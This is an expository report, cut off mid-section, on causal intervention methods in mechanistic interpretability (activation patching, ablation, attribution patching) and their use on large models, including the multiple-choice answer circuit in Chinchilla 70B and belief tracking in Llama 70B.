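# Causal intervention studies on language models of 70 billion parameters and more

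## What patching and ablation measure, and what changes with size

In causal intervention studies, researchers change the numbers a language model computes on its way to an answer and measure how the answer changes. These studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers can learn what information an internal state contains by reading it, and can intervene to find out whether the rest of the model uses that information.

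Researchers developed these methods on small models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They noted that the seminal work had used transformers with only two layers, and that a well-known later analysis had used a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Some abilities appear only in much larger models, so work on small ones cannot explain them. In principle the same experiments work at any size, but a large model has far more parts to test and each test takes more compute.

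### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that brings these experiments to lay users, reports that Llama 3.1 70B needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector and refines it through a stack of layers. An activation is any vector that a part of the model computes while processing a token.

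Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this as

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads and m(l) is the output of its MLP. Layers only ever add. A later part can cancel an earlier contribution, but only by adding its opposite.

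Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value vector from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the stream at the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and values determine what it copies. The MLP, the feed-forward part of a layer, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream.

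After the last layer the model divides the stream by its root mean square (RMS) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, W. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a final softmax turns logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, provided the RMS keeps the value it had in the original run. For Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 heads in each, the formula of Lieberum and colleagues amounts to

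logits = (1/RMS) · W · (sum of 5,120 head outputs + sum of 80 MLP outputs)

with one further term, which they leave out, for the vector the token started with. Each head and each MLP thus has its own share in every logit. Treating the RMS as fixed is an approximation. It is a good one when a researcher changes a single part, since the last few layers dominate the RMS, and it may fail when someone sets parts of those layers to zero.

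### One patching experiment, step by step

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the residual stream after layer 20 carries the landmark's identity at the last token of its name. The numbers below are invented.

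1. In the source run, the model processes the Louvre prompt and the researcher saves the activation in question. The logit of "Paris" is 16 and that of "Rome" is 11, so the logit difference (Paris minus Rome) is +5.
2. In the destination run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt. "Paris" gets 10 and "Rome" gets 14, a difference of −4.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but after layer 20 the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual. "Paris" now gets 13 and "Rome" 11.5, a difference of +1.5.

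The patch moved the logit difference by 5.5 of the 9 points that separate the two prompts, or 61%. A sweep repeats the third step for other layers, positions and parts to find which of them carry the behaviour, which is called localization.

The choice of prompts determines what such a sweep can find. A part that only represents that a city name should come next has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. If the source prompt had been the Italian for "The Colosseum is in", the sweep would have located the parts that represent the prompt's language instead of those that represent the landmark.

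The choice of metric also affects the results. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it cancels out parts that favour both cities equally, and because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. Probability is not close to linear, since adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead. In the example, a patch that disrupted the model's computation and left both cities with equal logits would score 4 of the 9 points without carrying any information about Paris. This is a reason to inspect the two logits separately. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found on models of up to 6 billion parameters that different metrics and ways of altering the prompt could lead to different interpretations.

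### Three ways to remove a part

Ablation removes a part's contribution. Zero ablation replaces its activation with zeros, mean ablation uses the average over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation uses the value from an unrelated prompt or from one that differs in the detail under study. Zero has no special meaning inside a transformer, and a zeroed activation may push later layers into states that don't occur in normal use. Resampling inserts a value that the model does produce, but a single replacement can give a noisy result; McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements.

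These operations can differ a good deal in strength, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them on a single scale. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, the untouched value 4 is a dose of +1, the midpoint 3 is 0 and the swapped value 2 is −1. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3, well past a full swap, while a dataset mean of 3.5 would be +0.5 and remove only half the signal. Two researchers who "remove" this neuron by different methods could easily disagree about its importance. The paper's experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the arithmetic does not depend on size.

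### Direct and total effects

An attention head A can affect the logits B directly and through a later part of the model, C. If a researcher changes A's output and lets everything after it recompute, the change in B is A's total effect. If B receives A's new output while C keeps its old value, the change in B is A's direct effect. These effects are easy to separate in a transformer because the input to every part is a sum, so the researcher can subtract A's old output from B's input, add the new one, and leave C's input unchanged.

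McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a useful part was smaller than its direct effect in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. The total effect might be expected to be at least as large, since removal also deprives later parts of their input. The usual explanation is self-repair, in which later parts compensate for a patched or removed part. Suppose A adds 2 to the correct logit and C adds 1. After A is removed, C adds 2.2. The direct effect of A is 2, but the logit falls only from 3 to 2.2, so the total effect is 0.8 and understates how much A contributed before its removal.

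It is still open to dispute whether the later parts repair anything when A is removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these parts always oppose A's signal in proportion to its strength, so removing A also removes their opposition. On either account, a small total effect is weak evidence that a part does nothing.

### Sufficient and necessary parts

Researchers can patch in two directions. In denoising, they insert an activation from a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, into a run on a corrupted prompt, which does not. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it. In noising, a resampling ablation, they insert a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation they replaced was necessary to maintain it.

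Noising and denoising can pick out different parts of the same circuit, which is a set of model parts and the connections between them that together carry out a task. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If the output needs only one of the two, corrupting either alone does no harm because the other still works, and restoring either is enough to recover the behaviour. Noising therefore finds both parts in the first case and misses both in the second, while denoising does the opposite.

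Another limit of denoising is that it finds only a cross-section of the circuit, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge for their experiments on Chinchilla. A late activation from a clean run already contains the results of all the earlier computation, so restoring it can restore the behaviour without repairing the earlier components.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the noising effect of a part equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how far the part's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. With outputs of 1 and 0, the "both" gate gives 1 = 0 + 1 and the "either" gate gives 0 = 1 − 1. This interaction term is often large in real models. When they ranked attention heads by each effect, the correlation between the rankings was 0.996 on a task where the prompts differed only in whether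 one word was singular or plural, but 0.10 on a number-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. Labels like "sufficient" and "necessary" therefore apply to a part only relative to a pair of prompts. The scores of parts patched one at a time also don't reliably predict the effect of patching them together.

### The cost of a sweep at 70 billion parameters

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass (one complete run of the model on a prompt) for every activation it tests. Chinchilla 70B has 80 × 64 = 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, for a total of 5,200 parts. Patching each part at all token positions at once, or only at the last position, takes 5,200 passes per prompt pair, plus two for the source and destination runs. Testing every position separately multiplies the 5,200 passes by the number of tokens in the prompt. Testing single neurons takes far more passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024)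 count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

| Exact patching in Chinchilla 70B | Passes per token position | Passes for 100 tokens | Passes for 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head and MLP | 5,200 | 520,000 | 5.3 million |
| Every MLP neuron | 2.6 million | about 260 million | 2.7 billion |

At ten passes a second, the 520,000 passes would take over 14 hours and the 2.7 billion more than eight years. Those times are for one prompt pair, and a finding about a task in general needs an average over many. Chinchilla has about 36 times as many heads as the smallest GPT-2, which has 144, and each pass takes roughly 600 times as much arithmetic, assuming arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A sweep over heads therefore takes about 20,000 times as much arithmetic, on hardware that must also have room for the whole model.

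Measuring direct effects takes the least compute. Because the logits are a sum of the parts' contributions, one forward pass per prompt is enough to compute the direct effects of all 5,200 parts at the last position. The researcher saves each part's output, divides it by the RMS and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Lieberum and colleagues did this for 128 prompts, which took 128 passes, while exact patching at that position would have taken 665,600. They then used exact patching only for the few parts with the largest direct effects. Measuring direct effects misses any part that acts only through later ones, including everything at earlier token positions.

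Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposes estimating total effects with gradients. The method multiplies the difference between the source and destination activations by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the destination activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every activation in the model, and take about as much compute as four forward passes. For GPT-2 XL and 100 tokens, Nanda estimated that this reduces the compute needed for heads by a factor of 30,000. The same calculation for Chinchilla's 5,120 heads gives a factor of 128,000.

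The gradient estimate depends on the model responding roughly linearly to a patch, which it often does not. Nanda found the estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for a whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways it misses important parts. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient is close to zero, so a large change in the query or key seems not to matter. And when a part's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimate far too small. *RelP* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Large the estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, and describes an alternative that reaches 0.956 with similar compute.

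*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the method's error to how later layers respond, not to the patched part. It proposes making a quick estimate of every effect, flagging the doubtful ones and correcting only those with a second-order term. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead measures a small sample of effects exactly and uses the errors in that sample to adjust the other estimates. On single prompts, this lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same effort to check the largest estimates.

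None of these checks used a model as large as 70 billion parameters. The largest model had 12 billion in Kramár and colleagues' study, 9 billion in Zhang and Wang's, and 32 billion in Zhang, Zheng and Wang's. Researchers who use gradients on a larger model can still patch the top candidates exactly. This reveals parts whose effects the estimate overstated, but not parts whose effects it wrongly put near zero, which are harder to find in models with more parts.

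### Which models count as large

This report counts a model as large if its size is known to be at least 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla 70B qualifies because Google DeepMind has disclosed its size, even though its weights are not public. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama also qualify, as do a number of later open-weight models. Some developers, including Anthropic, do not disclose the size of their proprietary models. Experiments on those models are relevant evidence about the methods, but this report labels them "undisclosed size" because they cannot support a claim about what happens at a particular number of parameters.

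## Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla 70B picks the right letter in a multiple-choice test. Their questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gives the subject, the question and four answers labelled (A) to (D), then ends with "Answer: (". The open bracket makes the model predict the letter alone. Without it, the model splits its probability among several nearly identical tokens, such as the letter with and without a space in front.

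### Why the task called for a large model

To score a point on MMLU, a model must work out which answer is right and then output the letter beside it. Two smaller versions of Chinchilla could not match the answer to its letter. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and scored it both by letter and by the text of the answer.

| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
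| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing scores 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model did better than that when scored on the text of the answers, but not when scored on their letters. This suggests that it had some of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the right letter.

A made-up task that needs no knowledge supports this reading. The prompt asks which option corresponds to "concent", and one of the four options is "concent". Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance. The smaller models' average loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter) was ln 4, or about 1.39, which is what a model gets by giving each letter a probability of 25%. They had learned to answer with one of the four letters, but not how to pick the correct one.

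The small models' lack of this skill was a good reason to study the large one, though Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the small models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard. Later results support this explanation. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task, in which the prompt states that corn is yellow and then asks for the colour of corn. Qwen 2.5, with only 1.5 billion parameters, scored well above chance. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo went from near-random to near-perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, early in a run of about 652,000. The skill therefore doesn't require 70 billion parameters. The Chinchilla study tests whether researchers can find a fairly simple mechanism among 5,200 heads and MLPs.

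The researchers traced only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer. They used six MMLU topics on which the model does particularly well, and the prompts they analysed contained no solved examples. They found that largely the same heads and MLPs were involved in the made-up task, so the mechanism seems to concern letters rather than the subject matter of MMLU.

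### The 45 parts that write the letter

The search began with direct effects. For a head or MLP whose output at the last token of prompt p is f(p), the direct contribution to the logits is

Δ(p) = (1/RMS) · W · f(p)

with RMS and W as in the formula for the logits. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers kept the four numbers for A, B, C and D and subtracted their mean:

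net Δ(p) = Δ(p) for A, B, C, D − mean of the four

A component's score is the amount it adds to the correct letter's logit minus the mean amount it adds across all four letters. If A is correct and a head adds 3 to the logit of A and 1 to each of the others, the mean is 1.5 and the head scores +1.5. An MLP that adds 2 to all four logits scores zero because it doesn't change the gap between the correct letter and the others.

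Because of this choice, the score ignores parts of the model that help it answer with a letter rather than some other token. The researchers found several such parts while exploring but did not study them further. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would have kept these parts, but it would also have mixed two questions: how the model comes to answer with a letter, and how it selects which letter.

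Averaged over 128 prompts, a few parts of the model had fairly large scores and many had small ones. The top 45 parts (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect summed over the whole model. This sum excludes the parts that consistently lower the correct letter's logit, so the 80% is not a share of the final logit.

To check the list, the researchers patched all 45 parts at once. For example, they took the parts' outputs from a prompt whose answer was C and inserted them into a run on a prompt whose answer was A. The model then mostly answered C, and the patch recovered most of the accuracy and loss that the model reaches on the C prompt.

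That result shows that the 45 outputs are enough to set the answer. Because it comes from a denoising test, it gives much less evidence about how the model finds the answer.

Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 parts one at a time to measure their total effects, which tracked the direct effects only loosely. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They suggested that later layers may reduce logits that are too strong. They also said the gap could be an artefact, either of mixing activations from two prompts or of holding the RMS fixed when computing the direct effect.

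Head 18 of layer 24 (L24 H18) was surprising in the opposite way. Its direct effect was small but its total effect was unusually large, so it works mainly through later parts of the model.

Effects also varied widely around the averages. One head had a median total effect of zero over 1,024 prompts but a sizeable effect on some of them. On prompts where B was correct, almost all of the 45 parts had a negative total effect, as if each made the right answer less likely. The researchers could not explain this but suspected self-repair. They had planned to drop parts with a low total effect from the list but decided against it. The list of 45 is therefore based on direct effects and the joint patch, and may include parts whose contributions later layers cancel.

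Most of the 13 MLPs specialized in one or two answer letters. They contributed strongly when one of those letters was correct, and had little effect or did some harm when the answer was another letter. The study treats each MLP as a single unit, so it does not show which neurons are responsible.

### Four kinds of head and their inputs

The researchers sorted the 32 heads by where they read from at the last token. Attention weights alone can mislead here, since a head may put a large weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and so copy almost nothing. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector. The heads fell into four rough groups, with no sharp boundaries:

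- Correct letter heads read from the label of the correct answer. L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect, is one of them.
- Uniform heads read about equally from all four labels.
- Single letter heads read mostly from one label, and it is the same label whatever the answer is.
- Amplification heads read from the last few tokens of the prompt. They sit late in the network, and the researchers guess that they strengthen information that has already reached the end of the prompt.

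A single-letter head is unlikely to solve the task alone, because its behaviour does not seem to depend on which answer is correct, but several of them might solve it together. Good benchmark performance may therefore come from a mixture of components, some that use a general method and others whose narrow behaviours happen to combine into correct answers. The study concentrates on the correct-letter heads because they appear to use the general method.

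These heads read from the labels, not from the texts of the answers. Because attention heads never read from later positions, the model's representation of the label (C) cannot contain any information about the text of answer C, which follows it. The information that C is correct must therefore reach the heads from another source.

To find which earlier parts of the model direct the attention of the correct letter heads, the researchers used path patching, which changes what one part receives from another and leaves every other connection alone. They replaced each earlier part's output at the last token, but only where it entered the query of a correct letter head, and checked whether that head's attention moved to a different label. Six heads had the strongest effect, most prominently L24 H18. Three of the six (L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20), which the researchers call content gatherers,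 attend to the last tokens of the correct answer's text. They sometimes split their attention between two answers, perhaps when the model is uncertain. The other three attend mostly to the final two tokens of the prompt and may strengthen the signal.

This explains the spike at L24 H18, which has little direct effect on the logits but directs the attention of the correct letter heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found heads with a similar role in a task about the colours of objects. When they blocked these heads from reading the object named in the question, the model chose at random among the three colour options. This tested whether the heads were necessary, whereas the path patching in Chinchilla shows only that the content gatherers influence the later heads.

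The correct letter heads also need information about which letter to promote once they have found the right label. A diffuse set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, builds up this information at the label positions. These MLPs have the same function whichever answer is correct, and different correct letter heads use the outputs of different MLPs.

On a question whose answer is C, the proposed mechanism runs like this:

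1. At each label, MLPs write which letter the label is.
2. At the last token, content gatherers read from the end of answer C's text and write into the residual stream that this answer is the right one.
3. Correct letter heads turn that information into a query that matches the key at label C.
4. They copy the letter's identity from label C and raise the logit of "C".
5. Amplification heads may strengthen the result.

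The researchers did not validate every link, and the last step is a guess based on attention patterns. They also did not explain how the text of an answer collects at its last token, or how the content gatherers select the correct answer. They speculated that a content gatherer's query holds a compressed version of the question, which is compared with each answer's text.

### What the queries and keys encode

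Finding that a head attends to the correct label does not explain what information the head uses. Lieberum and colleagues saw this gap as a weakness in earlier circuit studies, which usually traced where information flows but not what it is. If researchers know what a query encodes, they should be able to predict what the head will do on prompts they have not tried.

For each correct letter head, they collected the query at the last token and the keys at the four labels over 1,024 prompts. They then split every vector into its average over the prompts and a deviation from that average, written here as q̄ + δq and k̄ + δk. The dot product that sets the attention becomes a sum of four terms:

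q · k = q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·δk

The two terms that contain k̄ are the same for all four labels, so they cannot make the head attend to one label more than the others. The term q̄·δk could do so, but only if the key of the correct label itself encoded that the label was correct. Only δq·δk carried information about the correct answer. This is also evidence against a rival account, in which each label position stores whether one of the earlier answers was correct and the heads attend to the position with that mark.

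Singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, reduced these deviations to three dimensions. Those three captured 65 to 80% of the variance in queries and keys. Subtracting the average from any four points leaves them in at most three dimensions, so the number three is not itself a finding. The important question is whether the head uses anything else to choose between the labels.

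The correct letter heads seem to need only three dimensions of their queries and keys. The researchers recomputed the heads' attention from three-dimensional queries and keys, patched it in at the last token, and got the same effect as with the full vectors. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for a question whose answer is C points towards the C corner. The queries form blurrier clusters than the keys, which may reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

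A direction in this space could represent "the letter C" or "the third item in a list". To tell these apart, the researchers changed the prompts and repeated the test.

| Change to the prompt | Result with three-dimensional attention |
|---|---|
| None | Same effect as full attention |
| Full stops or semicolons between the options | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
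| Random capitals as labels, such as O, E, B, P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | No visible contribution from the correct letter heads |

The evidence suggests that the space encodes a mixture of the letters A to D and the place in the list, or a representation of order that works better for A to D because the model was trained on many more lists with those labels. With random capitals as labels, the patch should have recovered nothing if the space encoded only the letters A to D, and everything if it encoded only the place in the list. A third possibility is that the space encodes the token's position in the prompt, but this is partly ruled out because the patch worked even though the paired prompts had different lengths.

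The result for numbers is harder to interpret because Chinchilla did poorly with 1 to 4 as labels even without patching. The prompt also had to differ in other ways, since the tokenizer would otherwise have merged each number with its brackets into one token. A brief analysis suggested that the labels' value vectors were intact but the heads barely attended to them, which would mean that the heads failed at matching queries to keys rather than at copying.

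The geometry shows what goes wrong with unfamiliar labels. In L40 H62, keys from the altered prompts pointed in nearly the same directions as the original ones, and so, less exactly, did most queries. But they lay closer to the average, which weakens the head's preference for the right label. Suppose that the right label leads the other three by 4 in the softmax. It then gets about 95% of the attention they share. If the deviations in query and key both shrink to half their length, the lead falls to 1 and the share to about 48%. The head still prefers the right label, but it copies a blend of all four. (These figures are invented.)

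### The pseudocode and its faults

The researchers tried to write down what a correct letter head does as a short computer program. In words, it has five steps:

1. Compute an item number for every token (`item_nums`, the keys).
2. Compute the item number of the correct answer from the last token (`correct_item_num`, the query).
3. Find the position where the two match best.
4. Look up which token stands there (`token_identities`, the values).
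5. Raise the logit of that token.

They stress that these names are only approximately right. A variable called `item_nums` implies that the second item gets the number 2 whether its label is B, E or 2. In Chinchilla, the vector for the second item points in a similar direction in each case, but it is shorter for random letters and shorter still for numbers. A reader of the program would expect the head to handle a list labelled 1, 2, C, D without trouble. The measurements don't show that it can, and predictions would be most useful for unusual inputs like this.

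The third step also simplifies the model by picking a single best position, whereas a real attention head takes a weighted average over all positions. The difference is small with the labels A to D, because one weight dominates, but not with labels that produce weaker matches.

The program also has no step that excludes tokens that are not labels. The researchers suspect that the average query q̄, the part of the vector they removed before the analysis, does this by matching any label and no other token.

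Similarly, three dimensions captured 80 to 90% of the variance in the values for A to D but performed poorly for other labels. The name `token_identities` suggests that these heads can copy any token, but they may not be able to. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that program-like descriptions suit a rough account of a circuit, but that a detailed account probably has to be given in terms of linear algebra.

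The program also covers only one kind of head on one kind of prompt. The study did not examine ordinary text, where the same heads may do other work.

### Where other models read the answer

Later researchers have looked for multiple-choice circuits in models with public weights, most of them far smaller than Chinchilla. They agree that a few attention heads account for most of the effect on the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues used two versions of each question, one with the right answer at A and one with it at B, and patched the last token's residual stream from one version into the other, layer by layer. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the answer switched at layer 24, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. In the later layers, one to four of the 32 heads wrote noticeably to the answer letters. The same layers mattered for MMLU, for the colour task and for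 HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible ending to a short text.

The MLPs in Olmo raised the logits of all four letters by almost the same amount, whereas most of the 13 MLPs in Chinchilla favoured particular letters. The specialised MLPs may therefore be peculiar to Chinchilla rather than typical of multiple-choice circuits.

The study closest to Chinchilla in model size is *Listening to the Wise Few*, by Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024). They examined 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including several versions of Llama 70B. For each attention head, they computed the dot product between the query at the last token and the key at the line break after each option, and took the option with the highest value as the head's answer. They chose the best head on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. In every model they found what they call select-and-copy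 heads, whose answers are often better than the model's own.

| Accuracy without solved examples | Llama 3 70B: model | Llama 3 70B: best head | Llama 3.1 70B: model | Llama 3.1 70B: best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% | 72.9% | 75.9% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 82.0% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 85.2% |
| HaluDialogue (continuing a dialogue) | 44.3% | 67.8% | 18.9% | 68.7% |

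Each question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. These options may account for some of the gap on HaluDialogue, where Llama 3.1 70B scored lower than random guessing among the four real options would.

These scores are measured without intervening on the model. They also leave out its positional encoding, so a head can rank the right option first while its actual attention goes elsewhere. The causal evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy fell to near chance when Tulchinskii and colleagues set all the select-and-copy heads to zero. They compared this with zeroing the same number of random heads. Some of the drop in accuracy may still be a side effect of zero ablation.

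The heads in this study read from the end of an option, as the content gatherers do, rather than from its label. In prompts without solved examples, the label was almost useless for reading off the answer, although it worked for certain heads when the prompt contained five examples. Tulchinskii and colleagues regard the failure without examples as consistent with the Chinchilla findings. That is hard to reconcile with the correct letter heads, which read from the labels in prompts without examples. Tulchinskii and colleagues also suggest that there are several types of select-and-copy head, each with a different effect on the logits, and this fits both studies better.

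Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied heads of this kind in the most detail, in four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In Llama 3 8B, they patched in heads' outputs from the prompt without the passage. Head 24 of layer 17 did the most to restore the right answer, raising the probability of the correct option by 47 percentage points. Patching only this head's attention pattern, and not what it copies, raised it by 42 points, so nearly all of the change comes from which option the head attends to. Tulchinskii and colleagues report head (17, 24) as the best for HaluDialogue in Llama 3.1 8B. This may well be the same head in a later version of the model.

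Sun and colleagues compare the heads they found in the smaller models with those in Chinchilla, and consider them more similar to the content gatherers than to the correct letter heads. They also found a tetrahedron, but it appears in what a head copies from the option it has found, whereas in Chinchilla it appears in the keys a head uses to find a label.

The heads in the smaller models choose an option largely using a single direction in the residual stream at the end of each option. The option with the largest value along this direction gets the most attention. When the researchers raised this value for an option of their choice, the model picked that option more often. The query mainly sets how strongly the head prefers the leading option, not which option leads. This differs from the speculation that the queries of Chinchilla's content gatherers contain the question itself. The smaller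 models seem to compare the options with the question earlier, so that each option already has a score when the heads read it.

The same heads also affect answers when the prompt isn't meant to mislead the model. Sun and colleagues used questions whose correct answer was "cannot be determined" until the prompt supplied a further fact. They patched each head's output from the prompt with the fact into the prompt without it. In Llama 3 8B, patching the head from layer 17 again had the largest effect of the 1,024 heads and switched the answer to the right one in 45% of cases. In Qwen3 4B, patching the best head did so in only 6%.

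### When the model settles on an answer

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, object that studies such as the one on Chinchilla intervene mainly at the last token and may miss a decision that the model has already made. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from an activation, on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. After the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. When they shuffled the labels but kept the texts in the same order, the probe still identified the position of the chosen text but no longer its letter. The letter could be predicted only near the end of the prompt.

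They took this as evidence that a model first selects an option and then binds it to a letter. Their interventions support this only in part. When they patched the information about the selected option at the position just after the last option, the output hardly changed, but the same patch at the open bracket before the answer had a strong effect. The information can be read at the earlier position, but the model does not seem to use it in that form there.

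A second intervention gives better evidence for an early stage. Wong and colleagues trained another probe to predict, from the line break after each option, whether that option is correct. They then swapped this single score between a right and a wrong option. The swap closed 75 to 87% of the gap in the logit of the newly favoured letter in Llama 3.2 3B, and 38 to 45% in Qwen3 8B. Later parts of these models therefore use a score at the end of each option, much as Sun and colleagues found. Chinchilla's content gatherers read from a similar position, so it plausibly has a similar score there, but no one has tested this in that model.

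Another method supports the split between choosing a place and naming a letter. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that the model computes a pointer to the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. They trained a search for directions in the residual stream that behave like this pointer when patched, and found the pointer in the middle layers, at the label of the right answer and then at the last token. Chinchilla's correct letter heads would fit this, since their keys at the labels partly encode a place in the list.

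Unfamiliar labels separate the two steps. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Olmo and Qwen 2.5 first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, although the prompt did not use those letters as labels. The models switched abruptly to the right symbols in a late layer, 29 of 32 in Olmo and 23 of 28 in Qwen. With the labels 1 to 4, Olmo did not first give probability to the letters, although Chinchilla had done badly with numbers. Patching in Olmo suggested that layer 24 encodes the answer's position and layer 29 its symbol.

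Labels also affect attention in models that process images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four heads in Qwen2.5-VL that attend strongly to one option's label, and finds that how strongly they do so depends on the set of symbols used as labels. A circuit mapped with the labels A to D may therefore be only part of what a model uses when the labels change.

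## Tracking characters' beliefs in Llama 70B and 405B

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 70B relies on order when it answers questions about what the characters in a story believe. Chinchilla's correct letter heads similarly seem to find an answer partly by its place in a list. The Chinchilla study started from the model parts with the largest effects, whereas Prakash and colleagues first wrote down an algorithm, then patched activations to check whether those activations behave like its variables.

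Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others know and believe. Behavioural tests of this ability in language models have given mixed results, and correct answers alone don't show whether a model follows a systematic procedure or relies on surface patterns in the text.

### The CausalToM stories

The researchers wrote a dataset of short stories, CausalToM, in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt ends by asking what one character believes is in one of the containers. It also states that characters form beliefs only by acting or by watching someone else act, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

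Some of the stories add who can see whom, which can change the answer.

| Question | Nobody sees the other | Bob can see Carla |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | beer | beer |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | unknown | coffee |

The two characters act on different containers, and nothing changes afterwards, so a character has either a true belief or none.

The researchers needed new stories because causal tests require pairs of prompts that differ in a single detail, and existing test stories often stop making sense after such a change. In one story from BigToM, an established theory-of-mind dataset, a gate releases floodwater, and the ending is incoherent if the gate stays closed. The researchers also needed a task that a model nearly always gets right. Of the 15 models they tried, only three scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about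 who can see whom.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 34.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.3% | 97.0% |

As with multiple-choice questions, the task does not require 70 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers.

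### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

The proposed algorithm gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a tag that records whether it is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second. The tag does not depend on the word itself, so any other name in Bob's place would get the same tag.

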